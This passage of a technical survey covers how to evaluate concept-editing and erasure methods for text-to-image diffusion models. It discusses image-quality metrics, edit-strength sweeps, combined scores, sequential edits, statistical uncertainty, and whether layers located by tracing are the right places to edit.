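Here x and x′ are two real images, y and y′ are two generated ones, and E is an average over such pairs. The function k is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two sets follow the same distribution, the three averages cancel. CMMD assumes no particular distribution, is unbiased and needs fewer images. However, it may miss details that CLIP's vectors represent poorly.

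FID is still standard, though it is often reported alongside other scores. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), which speeds up image generation, reports FID, CMMD, the CLIP score and ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated radiology images, recommends KID over FID for small samples. KID compares Inception features much as CMMD compares CLIP vectors.

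*Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) argues for replacing FID with cFreD, a version of the Fréchet distance that takes the prompts into account. The paper also tested a combination of FID and the CLIP score, which agreed with human rankings 60% of the time on one dataset but only 30% on another, where it did worse than either score alone. Although the paper is recommending its own metric, this result is a good reason not to merge FID and the CLIP score.

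A better metric, such as CMMD, won't solve dilution. If only 65 of 30,000 images are damaged, CMMD still averages over the other 29,935. Finding local damage requires more relevant prompts or a comparison of individual images.

### Comparing images in pairs

If the original and edited models use the same prompt and seed, the evaluator can measure how much the edit changed each image. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* defines preservation as the average difference between the two models' images from the same input, but in practice it compares each model's CLIP scores and detection rates. If half of the images gain two CLIP points and the other half lose two, this comparison shows no change.

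LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the difference between the two images directly. It runs both through an image network and compares their features at several layers:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ mean over positions of |wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(y))|²

Here, fₗ is the normalized feature vector at one position in layer l. The operator ⊙ multiplies it entry by entry by the weights wₗ, which are learned from human judgments of similarity. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a larger difference.

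LPIPS compares the images position by position, so moving a table to the other side of the kitchen raises the score even if the table looks just as good. Cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings from an encoder such as DINOv3 is less sensitive to layout, but it may miss a small defect like a distorted hand. Using both helps distinguish a rearranged scene from one with different contents.

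A changed image may still fit the prompt well. If "a kitchen with a wooden table" now produces a different kitchen with a wooden table, the change matters only to someone who needs to reproduce an earlier image from its seed. The evaluator should sort the before-and-after pairs by how much the image changed, then check whether the most changed images still fit their captions and whether they have new defects. The evaluator should also report the share of changed images separately from the share of damaged ones, so that a new layout alone does not count as harm.

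### How much change is a lot?

An average LPIPS of 0.2 on unrelated prompts is hard to interpret without reference values, and the unedited model can provide two. Running it twice with the same seed should give a score of almost zero, and anything higher indicates a difference in settings or numerical error. Running it with different seeds shows how much two equally valid images for the same prompt usually differ.

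The evaluator can also make a random change to the same weights, with the same total size as the edit. However, a random matrix affects all inputs about equally, while a closed-form edit mostly affects embeddings similar to the source. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, where text embeddings have 768 dimensions, a random matrix of size 1 moves an embedding of length one by about 1/√768, or 0.036. If the embedding's cosine similarity to the source is 0.1, a closed-form edit of the same size, made from that one source embedding, moves it by 0.1, nearly three times as far. The edit could therefore look unusually harmful just because it moved this embedding further.

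A random rotation gives a fairer comparison. Let ΔW = W′ − W be the edit's change to one matrix, and let the control model use W + RΔW, where R is a random rotation. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so |RΔWd| = |ΔWd| for every embedding d. Each word therefore moves as far at that layer as it did under the real edit, but in a random direction. Suppose images from unrelated prompts have an average LPIPS of 0.20 after the edit and 0.19 with the rotated changes. The edit is then probably no more disruptive than a random change that moves the same words equally far. If the rotated changes gave 0.05, the direction of the edit would be responsible for most of the disruption. The evaluator should repeat this with several rotations, since one could be unusually mild or harsh.

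### The quality cost of switching off neurons

When Basu and colleagues switched off 30, 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the located layers, image quality fell as more of the style disappeared. They measured style removal by scoring images against the text "style of [artist]", but described the loss of quality without scoring it.

We therefore know there is a trade-off, but not how much turning off 100 neurons instead of 50 lowers image quality. The prompts they list for this measurement each name one of six artists, so the results don't show how turning off the same neurons affects unrelated images, such as a photo of a kitchen. They also used largely the same scenes to choose the neurons and to test the removal.

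An evaluator could fill this gap by running the unedited model and the three dropout settings on a few hundred unrelated captions with the same seeds. The evaluator should report the paired difference, the CLIP score and the share of images in which people see new defects. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would provide a baseline. If switching off 100 random neurons damaged images of kitchens as much as switching off the 100 style neurons, the damage would come mostly from the number of neurons switched off. If the random neurons caused much less damage, that would support Basu and colleagues' suggestion that the style neurons also carry other visual information.

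### Loss of diversity

A model could generate the same excellent kitchen for every seed. Each image would match its caption and have no defects, so scores for single images would not reveal the problem. FID would probably not reveal it either, because the usual test generates one image for each of 30,000 captions. Most of the variety then comes from the captions, and FID's covariance term hardly depends on how much images for the same caption would differ.

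Gender balance, which Orgad and colleagues' profession edits aim to improve, is also a property of a set of images, and any single image could be a good picture of its profession even if the set is unbalanced. The edits made six of the 35 professions less balanced, including some that had started close to even. For designers, the share of women fell from 52% to 34%.

To measure diversity, the evaluator needs many seeds for each prompt. For example, 24 images of "a kitchen with a wooden table" form 276 pairs, and the average LPIPS across those pairs measures how much the images differ. A fall after the edit suggests the model has become more repetitive. But a rise isn't necessarily good, because incoherent images can also differ greatly.

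Precision and recall help to separate these cases. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) uses them to assess fidelity and coverage separately. The method draws a region around each reference image in feature space, extending to its third-nearest neighbor. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these regions. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one region drawn the same way around the generated images. The references are usually real images, but for an edit the evaluator can use the unedited model's images of the same prompts, made with new seeds. Low precision then means the edited model produces things the original did not, which may be damage. High precision with low recall means its images still look like the original's but cover less of their range. A second batch from the unedited model provides the baseline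 for both scores, since even an unchanged model won't reach 100%.

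## Choosing edit strength and comparing methods

Most editing methods have a setting for edit strength, and a stronger edit usually raises generality and lowers specificity. One method can therefore look more precise than another only because the evaluator ran it at a weaker setting. When He and colleagues moved TIME from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to XL, specificity rose from 66% to 79%, but generality fell from 70% to 51%. They suggest that XL's two text encoders may help keep a change local, but the drop in generality could also mean that the edits on XL were weaker.

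The effect of λ depends on the method and the model, so evaluators have to match methods by their results rather than use the same λ everywhere. TIME's default of 0.1 failed completely on XL. The main text of He and colleagues' paper gives 50 as the best value for XL, while the supplement describes an increase to 10,000. In EmbEdit, λ instead sets when the optimization stops, as a fraction of the original distance between two text representations.

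### How λ changes the scores

Orgad and colleagues tried eight values of λ on TIMED's eight validation entries. These are the results for the version of TIME they adopted, in percent:

| λ | Generality | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 0.1 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| 10 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| 1,000 | 57.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
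| 10,000 | 49.3 | 66.5 | 56.6 |
| 100,000 | 33.1 | 74.5 | 45.8 |

The rows for 0.1 and 100,000 show the same method at two strengths. A reader who took them for two different methods would conclude that one generalizes better and the other affects neighbors less.

Specificity barely changes over most of the range of λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10,000 lowered generality by 18.5 points and raised specificity by only 1.1 points. The closed-form edit helps explain why small values of λ give similar results. With a single source embedding c, the edit moves the source by |c|²/(λ + |c|²) of the full change. If |c|² were 10,000 (a made-up value), the share would be about 100% for any λ up to 10, then 99% at 100, 91% at 1,000, 50% at 10,000 and 9% at 100,000. Testing λ at 0.1, 1 and 10 would then compare nearly identical edits.

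The formula does not explain why specificity failed to recover between 1,000 and 10,000. This may be chance, since a 12-point change in one of eight edits moves the average by 1.5 points.

The best strength also differs between edits. In the gender experiments, the search for a balanced λ ended at 0.01 for housekeepers and 1,000,000 for clerks. This tuning did not always carry over to new prompts, and 92% of the test images of nurses still showed women. If an evaluator tunes one method for each edit and runs another at a fixed setting, the comparison partly measures the tuning. Each method should get the same number of attempts on the same validation edits.

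### Specificity at matched generality

For a fairer comparison, an evaluator can run each method at five or more edit strengths and plot a curve of specificity against generality for each. The evaluator then compares specificity at a level of generality that every method reaches. If a method has no run at exactly that level, the evaluator can estimate its specificity by interpolating linearly between the two nearest runs.

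For example, Orgad and colleagues' sweep covers four versions of TIME, which edit either the value matrices alone or both the key and value matrices, using either one or four wordings of the source and destination prompts. The table lists each version's specificity at 55.5% generality (interpolated for all but the first version) alongside its best harmonic mean at any λ.

| Version of TIME | Specificity at 55.5% generality | Best harmonic mean |
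|---|---|---|
| Values only, one wording | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| Values only, four wordings | 69.5 | 64.2 |
| Keys and values, one wording | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Keys and values, four wordings | 67.7 | 66.6 |

The two columns rank the versions in opposite orders. Orgad and colleagues chose the last version because it had the highest harmonic mean, but at this level of generality it did the most damage to neighbors. The first version did the least, but it never exceeded 55.5% generality, so someone who needs 65% could not use it. Its lead is also uncertain because it comes from one run on eight edits at λ = 0.01, and the formula becomes numerically unstable below that value.

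Curves can cross, so it is worth comparing them at two or three levels. An evaluator can instead fix specificity. For example, a provider that will accept a fall in specificity of at most five points should compare the generality each method achieves within that limit.

### Combined scores

Researchers often combine generality, G, and specificity, S, into one number. TIME's sweep uses the harmonic mean, which Orgad and colleagues describe as a heuristic. Arad and colleagues report a geometric mean under the name F1, although F1 normally refers to a harmonic mean:

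Harmonic mean = 2GS/(G + S)

Geometric mean = √(GS)

The harmonic and geometric means are similar when the two scores are close. ReFACT's generality of 88.0% and specificity of 79.2% on TIMED give a harmonic mean of 83.4 and a geometric mean of 83.5. But the unedited model, with 6.21% and 95.68%, gets 11.7 and 24.4. Comparing one paper's harmonic mean with another's geometric-mean "F1" could therefore make an edit look better when only the formula has changed.

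The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one method scores 40% for generality and 90% for specificity, and another scores 59% for both. The first method has the higher geometric mean (60% to 59%), but the second has the higher harmonic mean (59% to 55%).

Each formula implies an exchange rate between the two scores, which doesn't depend on how much harm an error such as a green wolf would cause. Differentiating shows that a small gain in generality is worth (S/G)² times as much as an equal gain in specificity under the harmonic mean, and S/G times as much under the geometric mean. At TIME's weakest setting, where G is 33.1 and S is 74.5, one point of generality is worth about five points of specificity under the harmonic mean and about two under the geometric mean.

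A combined score is still useful for choosing a setting if the evaluator picks the formula in advance. He and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.001 for EmbEdit, which gave 84.9% generality and 56.0% specificity on 24 samples. A rate of 0.01 gave 82.2% and 59.0%, and either mean would have been about a point higher at that rate.

### Many edits in one model

A provider with 50 changes to make will usually want them all in one model. Several studies have tested this, but in different ways:

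| Method | Edits | How the researchers applied them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 82 | Together | 89% efficacy, 75% generality, 47% specificity |
| TIME | 77 | In sequence | Only noise |
| EmbEdit | 77 | In sequence | 97% efficacy, 86% generality, 70% specificity |
| ReFACT | 90 | In sequence | Slightly below single edits on all three scores |
| DiffQuickFix | 10 | Together | CLIP scores for removed concepts similar to single edits |
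| DiffQuickFix | 50 | Together | CLIP score for artists' names down from 0.29 to 0.21 |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the methods. When TIME applies edits together, it combines them in one loss and solves it once, with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. If an evaluator applies the edits in sequence instead, each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one, so no penalty keeps the model close to the original weights.

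Later edits can also shift earlier ones. In the simplest case, with unit-length embeddings and λ at 0.1, a later edit moves an earlier source word by 0.09 of the later edit's full change if the similarity between the two source words is 0.1. After 76 later edits of equal size, the total shift would be about 0.8 of one full change if their directions were random, and 6.9 full changes if they all pointed the same way. The two TIME runs also differed in edit strength. Orgad and colleagues used λ = 1,000 for the joint solution, while He and colleagues say they used TIME's defaults on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the default is 0.1. The noise may therefore come from the difference in strength as well as from applying the edits in sequence.

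The test entries also differ. EmbEdit's efficacy was 93% in the single-edit test and 97% after 77 edits, but the single-edit test had 104 entries. He and colleagues removed 27 of them, including ambiguous cases, conflicts between edits, and cases they considered unrealistic, such as blue bananas. Part of the rise in efficacy may come from an easier test. Specificity still fell from 77% to 70%.

DiffQuickFix's results don't measure specificity at all, because Basu and colleagues scored these images only against the concepts they had removed.

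The evidence on whether ReFACT stays stable under many edits conflicts. Arad and colleagues alternated between edits from TIMED and RoAD in three different orders, measured the scores after every ten edits, and found only a slight drop. A later study by He and colleagues applied RoAD's edits in sequence and measured a specificity of 80.4%, compared with 97.5% for the unedited model. In the original single-edit test, specificity fell only from 99.4% to 95.4%. The later study used a smaller CLIP model as the judge and eight seeds, but the change of judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since the two baselines are close. The order of the edits or the implementation may have contributed. Until someone scores both sets of images with the same judge, it is safer to treat ReFACT's stability under many edits as unconfirmed.

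Gender edits also interfered with each other. When Orgad and colleagues edited all the professions together with one λ, the average imbalance fell from 0.57 to 0.48. It fell to 0.28 when they edited each profession in its own model, so the joint edit achieved about a third of the improvement.

Researchers have since made long sequences of erasures a separate problem, usually called continual unlearning. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tests every concept erased so far, not just the latest one. It also scores retention separately for concepts related to the erased ones and for the rest.

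*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) requires each update to keep the model's behavior on other prompts close to that of the previous model. This is a reasonable target for one step, but small losses can accumulate unnoticed over many steps. If every step preserved 99% of the remaining accuracy, about 61% of the original accuracy would be left after 50 steps. An evaluator should therefore also compare each stage with the original model.

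Work from 2026 looks more closely at how edits affect one another. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) presents sample images from a sequence of style removals in which erased styles do not return and other styles survive. Such images can reveal when an erased style has clearly returned, but they can't establish how often this happens. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for treating quality loss as a single quantity without analyzing its source.

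An evaluator can estimate how much damage comes from combining edits by also applying each edit alone to a clean model. Suppose accuracy on wolves falls by 2 points after an edit to "dog", by 3 after an edit to "fox" and by 20 after both. The separate effects add up to 5 points, so about 15 come from the combination.

### Uncertainty over edits

TIME's published generality on TIMED is 69.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points that covers only the variation between seeds. The spread between edits is probably much larger, because some edits succeed in almost every image and others in almost none.

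Suppose individual edit scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, an invented but plausible figure. With 104 edits, the standard error of the average is 30/√104, or about 3 points, and a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. With eight validation edits, the standard error is about 11 points.

Using more seeds would barely reduce the spread of scores. Each TIMED edit has five positive prompts with 24 seeds each, or 120 images. If these images vary independently and 69% succeed, chance alone would give an edit's score a spread of about 4 points. Removing that completely would reduce the overall spread from 30 points to 29.7.

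To compare two methods, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores on each edit, then average those differences. In the invented case, two separate averages would each have a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 4. But some edits are difficult for every method, so the differences within each edit usually vary less than the scores. If those differences had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average would have a standard error of 1.5. ReFACT's lead of 3 points in specificity on TIMED would be less than one standard error with separate averages and about two with differences calculated for each edit. Readers can only make this calculation if the researchers publish a score for every edit.

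The bootstrap does the same job without assuming a particular distribution:

1. Draw 104 edits at random from the 104, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the prompts, seeds and methods for each edit together, and calculate the difference between the methods.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

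Resampling individual images instead would treat 120 pictures of one edit as 120 separate tests. Closely related edits cause a milder version of this problem. For example, the list of removed entries in He et al. includes six Harry Potter characters, and the edits would make five of them female. Resampling such edits as a group is safer.

A sequential test applies all the edits to one model, so an early failure can affect every later score. The unit to repeat is therefore the whole sequence, and running it in three orders gives three results, however many edits it contains.

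### What to report

- The image model, the judge, and the strengths tried for each method, with the edits used for tuning.
- The number of test edits before and after filtering, and which ones the evaluator removed.
- Baseline and oracle scores from the same judge.
- Generality and specificity at several strengths, and specificity at matched generality.
- The formula for any combined score.
- The worst neighbor and the image-quality results at the chosen strength.
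- For many edits in one model, whether the evaluator applied them together or in sequence, the orders tried, any conflicts between edits, and later scores for the earlier edits.
- The number of edits, prompts and seeds, an interval from resampling edits, and the score of each edit.

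## Testing whether the located site matters

An edit that succeeds at a located site might have worked just as well somewhere else, so its success doesn't show that the site controls the concept. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues list three questions that a successful edit does not answer: whether edits work better where the localization signal is stronger, whether the change requires that site, and whether that site is the best one to edit.

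### Control edits

To answer these questions, an evaluator repeats the edit at other sites and changes nothing else.

| Where to make the edit | What it means if the scores match those at the located site |
|---|---|
| Each other single site | The edit can work in many places |
| Random sets of sites of the same size | Any small edit would do |
| All sites at once | Restricting the edit brings no benefit beyond saving computation |

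Each edit needs scores for efficacy, generality and specificity, because efficacy alone can miss differences between layers. Suppose edits at two layers both reach 95% efficacy and 80% generality, but specificity is 90% at the located layer and 70% at the other. Edits at either layer can change the concept, but the located layer is the better place to make them.

The same λ can produce a strong edit at one layer and a weak one at another, because its effect depends on the size of the vectors that enter the layer. The fairest way to compare sites is therefore by their specificity at matched generality. The sets of layers being compared should have the same number of weights as well as the same number of layers, because in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the key and value matrices of the widest cross-attention layers have four times as many weights as those of the narrowest.

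The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If the choice of site makes no difference, the located site will still beat all 19 random sets about once in 20 tries. Coming first on one edit is therefore weak evidence, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with several unrelated edits.

### Edits at different depths of the text encoder

Basu and colleagues ran part of this control in the 2023 study that introduced DiffQuickFix. They traced objects, styles, colors and actions through Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Only the first self-attention layer, at the subject's last token, could restore the concept.

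They then applied DiffQuickFix to each self-attention layer in turn. At layer 0, the images became less similar to the concept the edit was meant to change. At layers 1 to 11, CLIP similarity stayed high, and sample images looked like those from the unedited model.

The edit failed at 11 other sites, which is good evidence that the located site mattered for this edit. However, the comparison measures only efficacy, averaged over styles, objects and facts.

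Arad and colleagues got a very different result with ReFACT, which edits a feed-forward layer in the same kind of encoder. While choosing their settings, they made the same edits at layers 0 to 10. These are the scores on the validation entries, in percent:

| Layer | TIMED efficacy | TIMED generality | TIMED specificity | RoAD efficacy | RoAD generality | RoAD specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
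| 0 | 92.5 | 68.3 | 88.4 | 100 | 85.8 | 93.5 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 71.8 | 80.7 | 100 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 87.0 | 100 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| 3 | 95.5 | 73.0 | 85.3 | 100 | 88.2 | 93.1 |
| 4 | 91.5 | 68.4 | 87.6 | 100 | 83.8 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 93.0 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 100 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| 6 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 88.4 | 100 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 71.7 | 87.0 | 100 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 100 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
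| 9 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 86.6 | 100 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 96.2 |

The edit worked on its own prompt at every layer. On the test entries, efficacy was 98% at layer 9 for TIMED and 93% at layer 7 for RoAD. Someone who had tried only one of these layers could have concluded that the model stores the fact there.

The choice of layer made more difference to generality and specificity. On TIMED, layer 8 had the highest generality and the lowest specificity. The two scores had a correlation of about −0.6 across all 11 layers, so some layers may simply produce a stronger edit. On RoAD, layer 7 appears to avoid this tradeoff, with the highest generality and above-average specificity. But RoAD has only ten validation edits, so one edit that failed on all its positive prompts would lower generality by ten points.

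### Why the two results can both be correct

ReFACT's results show that an edit to this encoder doesn't have to be at layer 0. They don't refute the tracing result, or the finding that DiffQuickFix works only at layer 0, because the two studies differ in the component they edit, how they calculate the edit and the data they use.

DiffQuickFix changes the output matrix of a self-attention layer, which passes information between tokens. ReFACT changes the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, which many researchers regard as a store of associations. Arad and colleagues attribute ReFACT's advantage over TIME to the choice of component, because TIME still did poorly after they changed which token it edits and what it edits toward. But those versions of TIME did not use ReFACT's optimized values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the component.

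How each method calculates its edit may matter more. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. DiffQuickFix replaces what one layer adds for "Van Gogh" with what the same layer would have added for "painting". By layer 8, the running total contains a lot of information about Van Gogh, so changing one layer's contribution may have little effect. ReFACT instead searches for an output that brings the encoder's final vector close to the target's, so it can cancel out what earlier layers have added. This would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

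The data also differ. Basu and colleagues removed styles and objects as well as updating facts, while Arad and colleagues changed defaults, roles and appearances. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some edits overlap. For example, both studies changed the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden.

An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by applying both methods of calculating the edit to both components, at all 12 layers, for the same list of edits. If ReFACT's search also worked in self-attention layers 1 to 11, DiffQuickFix's failure there would be due to the values it inserts, not the site.

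The best layer to edit may also depend on the concept. When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to edit six emotions into pictures of people, edits at lower layers changed the facial expressions more than edits at deeper ones. They conclude that the lower layers encode more of the information about emotions. This is plausible, but an edit can also work by inserting information that the layer did not hold. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a separate localization method.

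### Sites in the denoising network

Tracing gave less clear-cut results in the denoising network of Stable Diffusion. Basu and colleagues found that many of its 70 layers could restore a concept, and that these layers differed between attributes. For instance, the first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing, although one in the middle of the network restored actions. Yet TIME edits the cross-attention layers successfully, so a layer that cannot restore a concept on its own can still be a good place to change it.

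By 2024, tracing had also proved hard to extend to other models. Basu and colleagues found no single causal layer in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd. They developed LocoGen as an alternative that searches the cross-attention layers directly:

1. Choose a number of adjacent layers, m, and start with the first m.
2. Give those layers a prompt without the concept, such as "a painting", and give all other layers the original prompt.
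3. Generate images for a list of prompts and average their CLIP scores.
4. Repeat this for every other group of m adjacent layers.
5. For styles and objects, keep the group whose images are least similar to the original prompts. For facts, keep the group whose images are most similar to the new fact.
6. Use the smallest m for which the best group passes a chosen threshold.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 16 cross-attention layers, m is 2. The pair that starts at layer 8 controls style, and the pair that starts at layer 6 controls objects and facts. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, the groups for style and facts start at layer 45, and the group for objects starts at layer 15.

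The search tries every adjacent pair of layers, so it also serves as a useful control for the swaps. However, only 15 of the 120 possible pairs are adjacent, so the search would miss two distant layers that control a concept together. Both located pairs are also among the six widest layers, in the middle of the network, where swapping the prompt might have a large effect on almost any concept. The three other adjacent pairs within those six layers would therefore be the most informative controls.

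OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, has the same sites as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues suggest that the sites depend more on the architecture than on the training data. But a fine-tuned model starts with the original model's weights, so it could have inherited the sites too.

### Located layers compared with all layers

To check whether it helps to edit only the sites that LocoGen finds, Basu and colleagues also updated all the cross-attention layers. They report that the localized edits were better for objects and facts, and that updating every layer gave incorrect results for some prompts.

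The evidence is a single figure of sample images, with no scores and no examples of styles. At the same λ, an edit to 16 layers is stronger overall than an edit to two, so the 16-layer edit may fail because it is too strong. TIME edits every layer and reached 83% efficacy on TIMED in Arad and colleagues' tests, so editing every layer does not always fail. A fairer test would tune λ separately for the two-layer and 16-layer edits, then compare their specificity at the same generality.

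This comparison also can't show that layers 6 and 8 are special, because editing any two layers might do less damage than editing all 16. To test whether they are, the evaluator needs to run LocoEdit at the other 14 pairs.

### Using CLIP to choose the site and judge the edit

LocoGen uses CLIP to choose a site, and the LocoEdit experiments also use CLIP to judge the edits. Both draw their prompts from the same sets. This overlap can make a site look more important than it is.

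If the evaluator reports the CLIP score from the search itself, part of the apparent effect is due to chance, because the search picked the pair of layers with the lowest score. Suppose all 15 pairs had the same true effect, and each average score had an independent random error of about 0.005. The lowest score would then be about 0.009 below the true value on average. The real errors are probably correlated, since neighboring pairs share a layer, which would make the difference smaller. Scoring the chosen pair again with new prompts and new seeds removes this bias.

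Testing on new prompts doesn't remove errors that CLIP makes on every prompt. A damaged image also has a low CLIP score, so the search may choose a site because the swap there blurs the picture. An edit at that site may also blur the image and receive a good score for removing the style, even on new prompts. A person or a question-answering model could catch this if the questions also cover damage.

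The evaluator therefore needs both new prompts and a different scoring method from the one used to choose the site. LocoGen's human study used human raters, but they rated only swaps at the chosen layers. Arad and colleagues chose ReFACT's layer on separate entries, which addresses the risk that it scored well by chance, but they used the same CLIP model to choose the layer and to compute the final scores.

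DiffQuickFix's result at layer 0 is less vulnerable to this problem, even though CLIP helped choose the site. The edits at layers 1 to 11 barely changed how the images looked, which is easy to see without CLIP. At layer 0, the fact updates also brought the images closer to the new fact, so damage cannot explain the whole effect.

### DeepFloyd: located sites where edits failed

LocoGen found sites in DeepFloyd, but they depended on the prompt as well as the type of concept. The group of layers started at layer 6 for prompts about the British monarch and at layer 12 for prompts about the president of the United States. For artistic styles, it started at layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet.

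When Basu and colleagues applied LocoEdit at these sites, the model produced images that did not make sense for the prompt. They attribute this to LocoEdit using only the subject's last token. The swap was a much larger intervention because it replaced the embeddings of the whole prompt. Basu and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, but swapping only the last token's embedding at the same layers could test it. If Van Gogh's style remains after that swap, LocoEdit had no realistic chance of removing it. If the style disappears, the problem more likely lies in the weight change, which also affects other inputs.

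They also suggest that mapping all the tokens could make the model lose too much information. Running LocoEdit at other layers of DeepFloyd would still be worthwhile. If it fails at every layer, the method is unsuitable for this model, and its failures are weak evidence about whether LocoGen found the right sites.

### Tracing and editing in language models

Hase and colleagues tested the relation between location and editing much more thoroughly, in language models. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They ran causal tracing on each fact and defined a layer's tracing effect as the share of the correct answer's lost probability that returned when they restored the activations around that layer.

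They then used ROME to insert a false answer at a single layer, and repeated this at several layers. Their measure of success was

Rewrite score = (p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the new answer certain. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at some layer should be easier to rewrite there.

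At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the poor results at that layer. Scores varied little across the other layers, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

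Their other experiments are more convincing on this point. They tried erasing and strengthening facts as well as replacing them, and used three other editing procedures besides ROME. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in an artificial task that resembled tracing itself, in which the edited model had to produce the correct answer from a noisy subject. The main result also held for paraphrases, nearby subjects and GPT-2 XL.

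Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where a fact passes through the model, but not necessarily where an edit can change it. ReFACT's success at all 11 layers fits this account well.

There are still reasons to defend localization. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing helped identify the subject's last token as important, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. DiffQuickFix and ReFACT also edit at that position. Hase and colleagues' experiments also cover only short factual prompts in two language models, so the results may not apply to artistic styles.

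DiffQuickFix doesn't show whether concepts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer are also easier to edit there, which is the relation that Hase and colleagues tested. It looks like a counterexample from image models because its edits worked only at the layer that tracing identified, but all the attributes traced to that same layer.

### Localization in diffusion transformers

Newer image models suit this test better because their concepts vary more in how localized they are. Zarei and colleagues studied six kinds of concept in PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. SANA concentrated information in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, swapping the prompt in the top blocks suppressed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more than it suppressed animals.

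The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso usually required six to eight, and Van Gogh about 12. Van Gogh is the usual example in this literature. LocoGen needed only two layers to remove his style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a result about where one model represents a style may not hold for another.

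The design also avoids much of the circularity in LocoGen. Zarei and colleagues ranked the blocks by attention, not by CLIP score, and tested them on separate prompts with CLIP, a question-answering model called LLaVA, and CSD for styles.

They report that fine-tuning only the located blocks preserved unrelated and surrounding content better than fine-tuning all blocks. It also gave better results when the task was to teach a model a new subject from a few photos. This supports changing fewer blocks, but showing that the choice of blocks matters requires a comparison with random sets of the same number of blocks.

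An evaluator could use the differences between artists to run a version of Hase and colleagues' test in PixArt-α. The evaluator would edit the top six blocks for each artist and check whether the styles that need fewer blocks are easier to remove. If Van Gogh's style disappears as completely as the more localized ones, the measured location is a poor guide to editing in this model too.

### Memorized images

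A related problem is that models can reproduce particular training images almost exactly. Some methods try to prevent this by finding and removing a small set of weights. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) examined two such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Removing the weights greatly reduced copying from the original prompts, but the model could still reproduce the images from other inputs. The two methods also chose inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. The study concludes that memorized images are not confined to a small part of the model.

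These results don't settle whether styles and objects are local. Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that removing one picture of a car requires a different method from removing the model's ability to draw cars. Their results also come from one older model, because no other model has a large public list of prompts known to reproduce training images.

The disagreement between methods does suggest a check for concepts that takes little compute. An evaluator can run two localization methods on the same concept, or one method on two sets of prompts, and compare the sites before making any edit. Two randomly chosen pairs of adjacent layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 share at least one layer 19% of the time, so agreement on a single concept is weak evidence, but agreement on most of 20 concepts would be hard to attribute to chance. Even then, the methods might agree only because they tend to select the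 same wide layers, so the control edits are still necessary.
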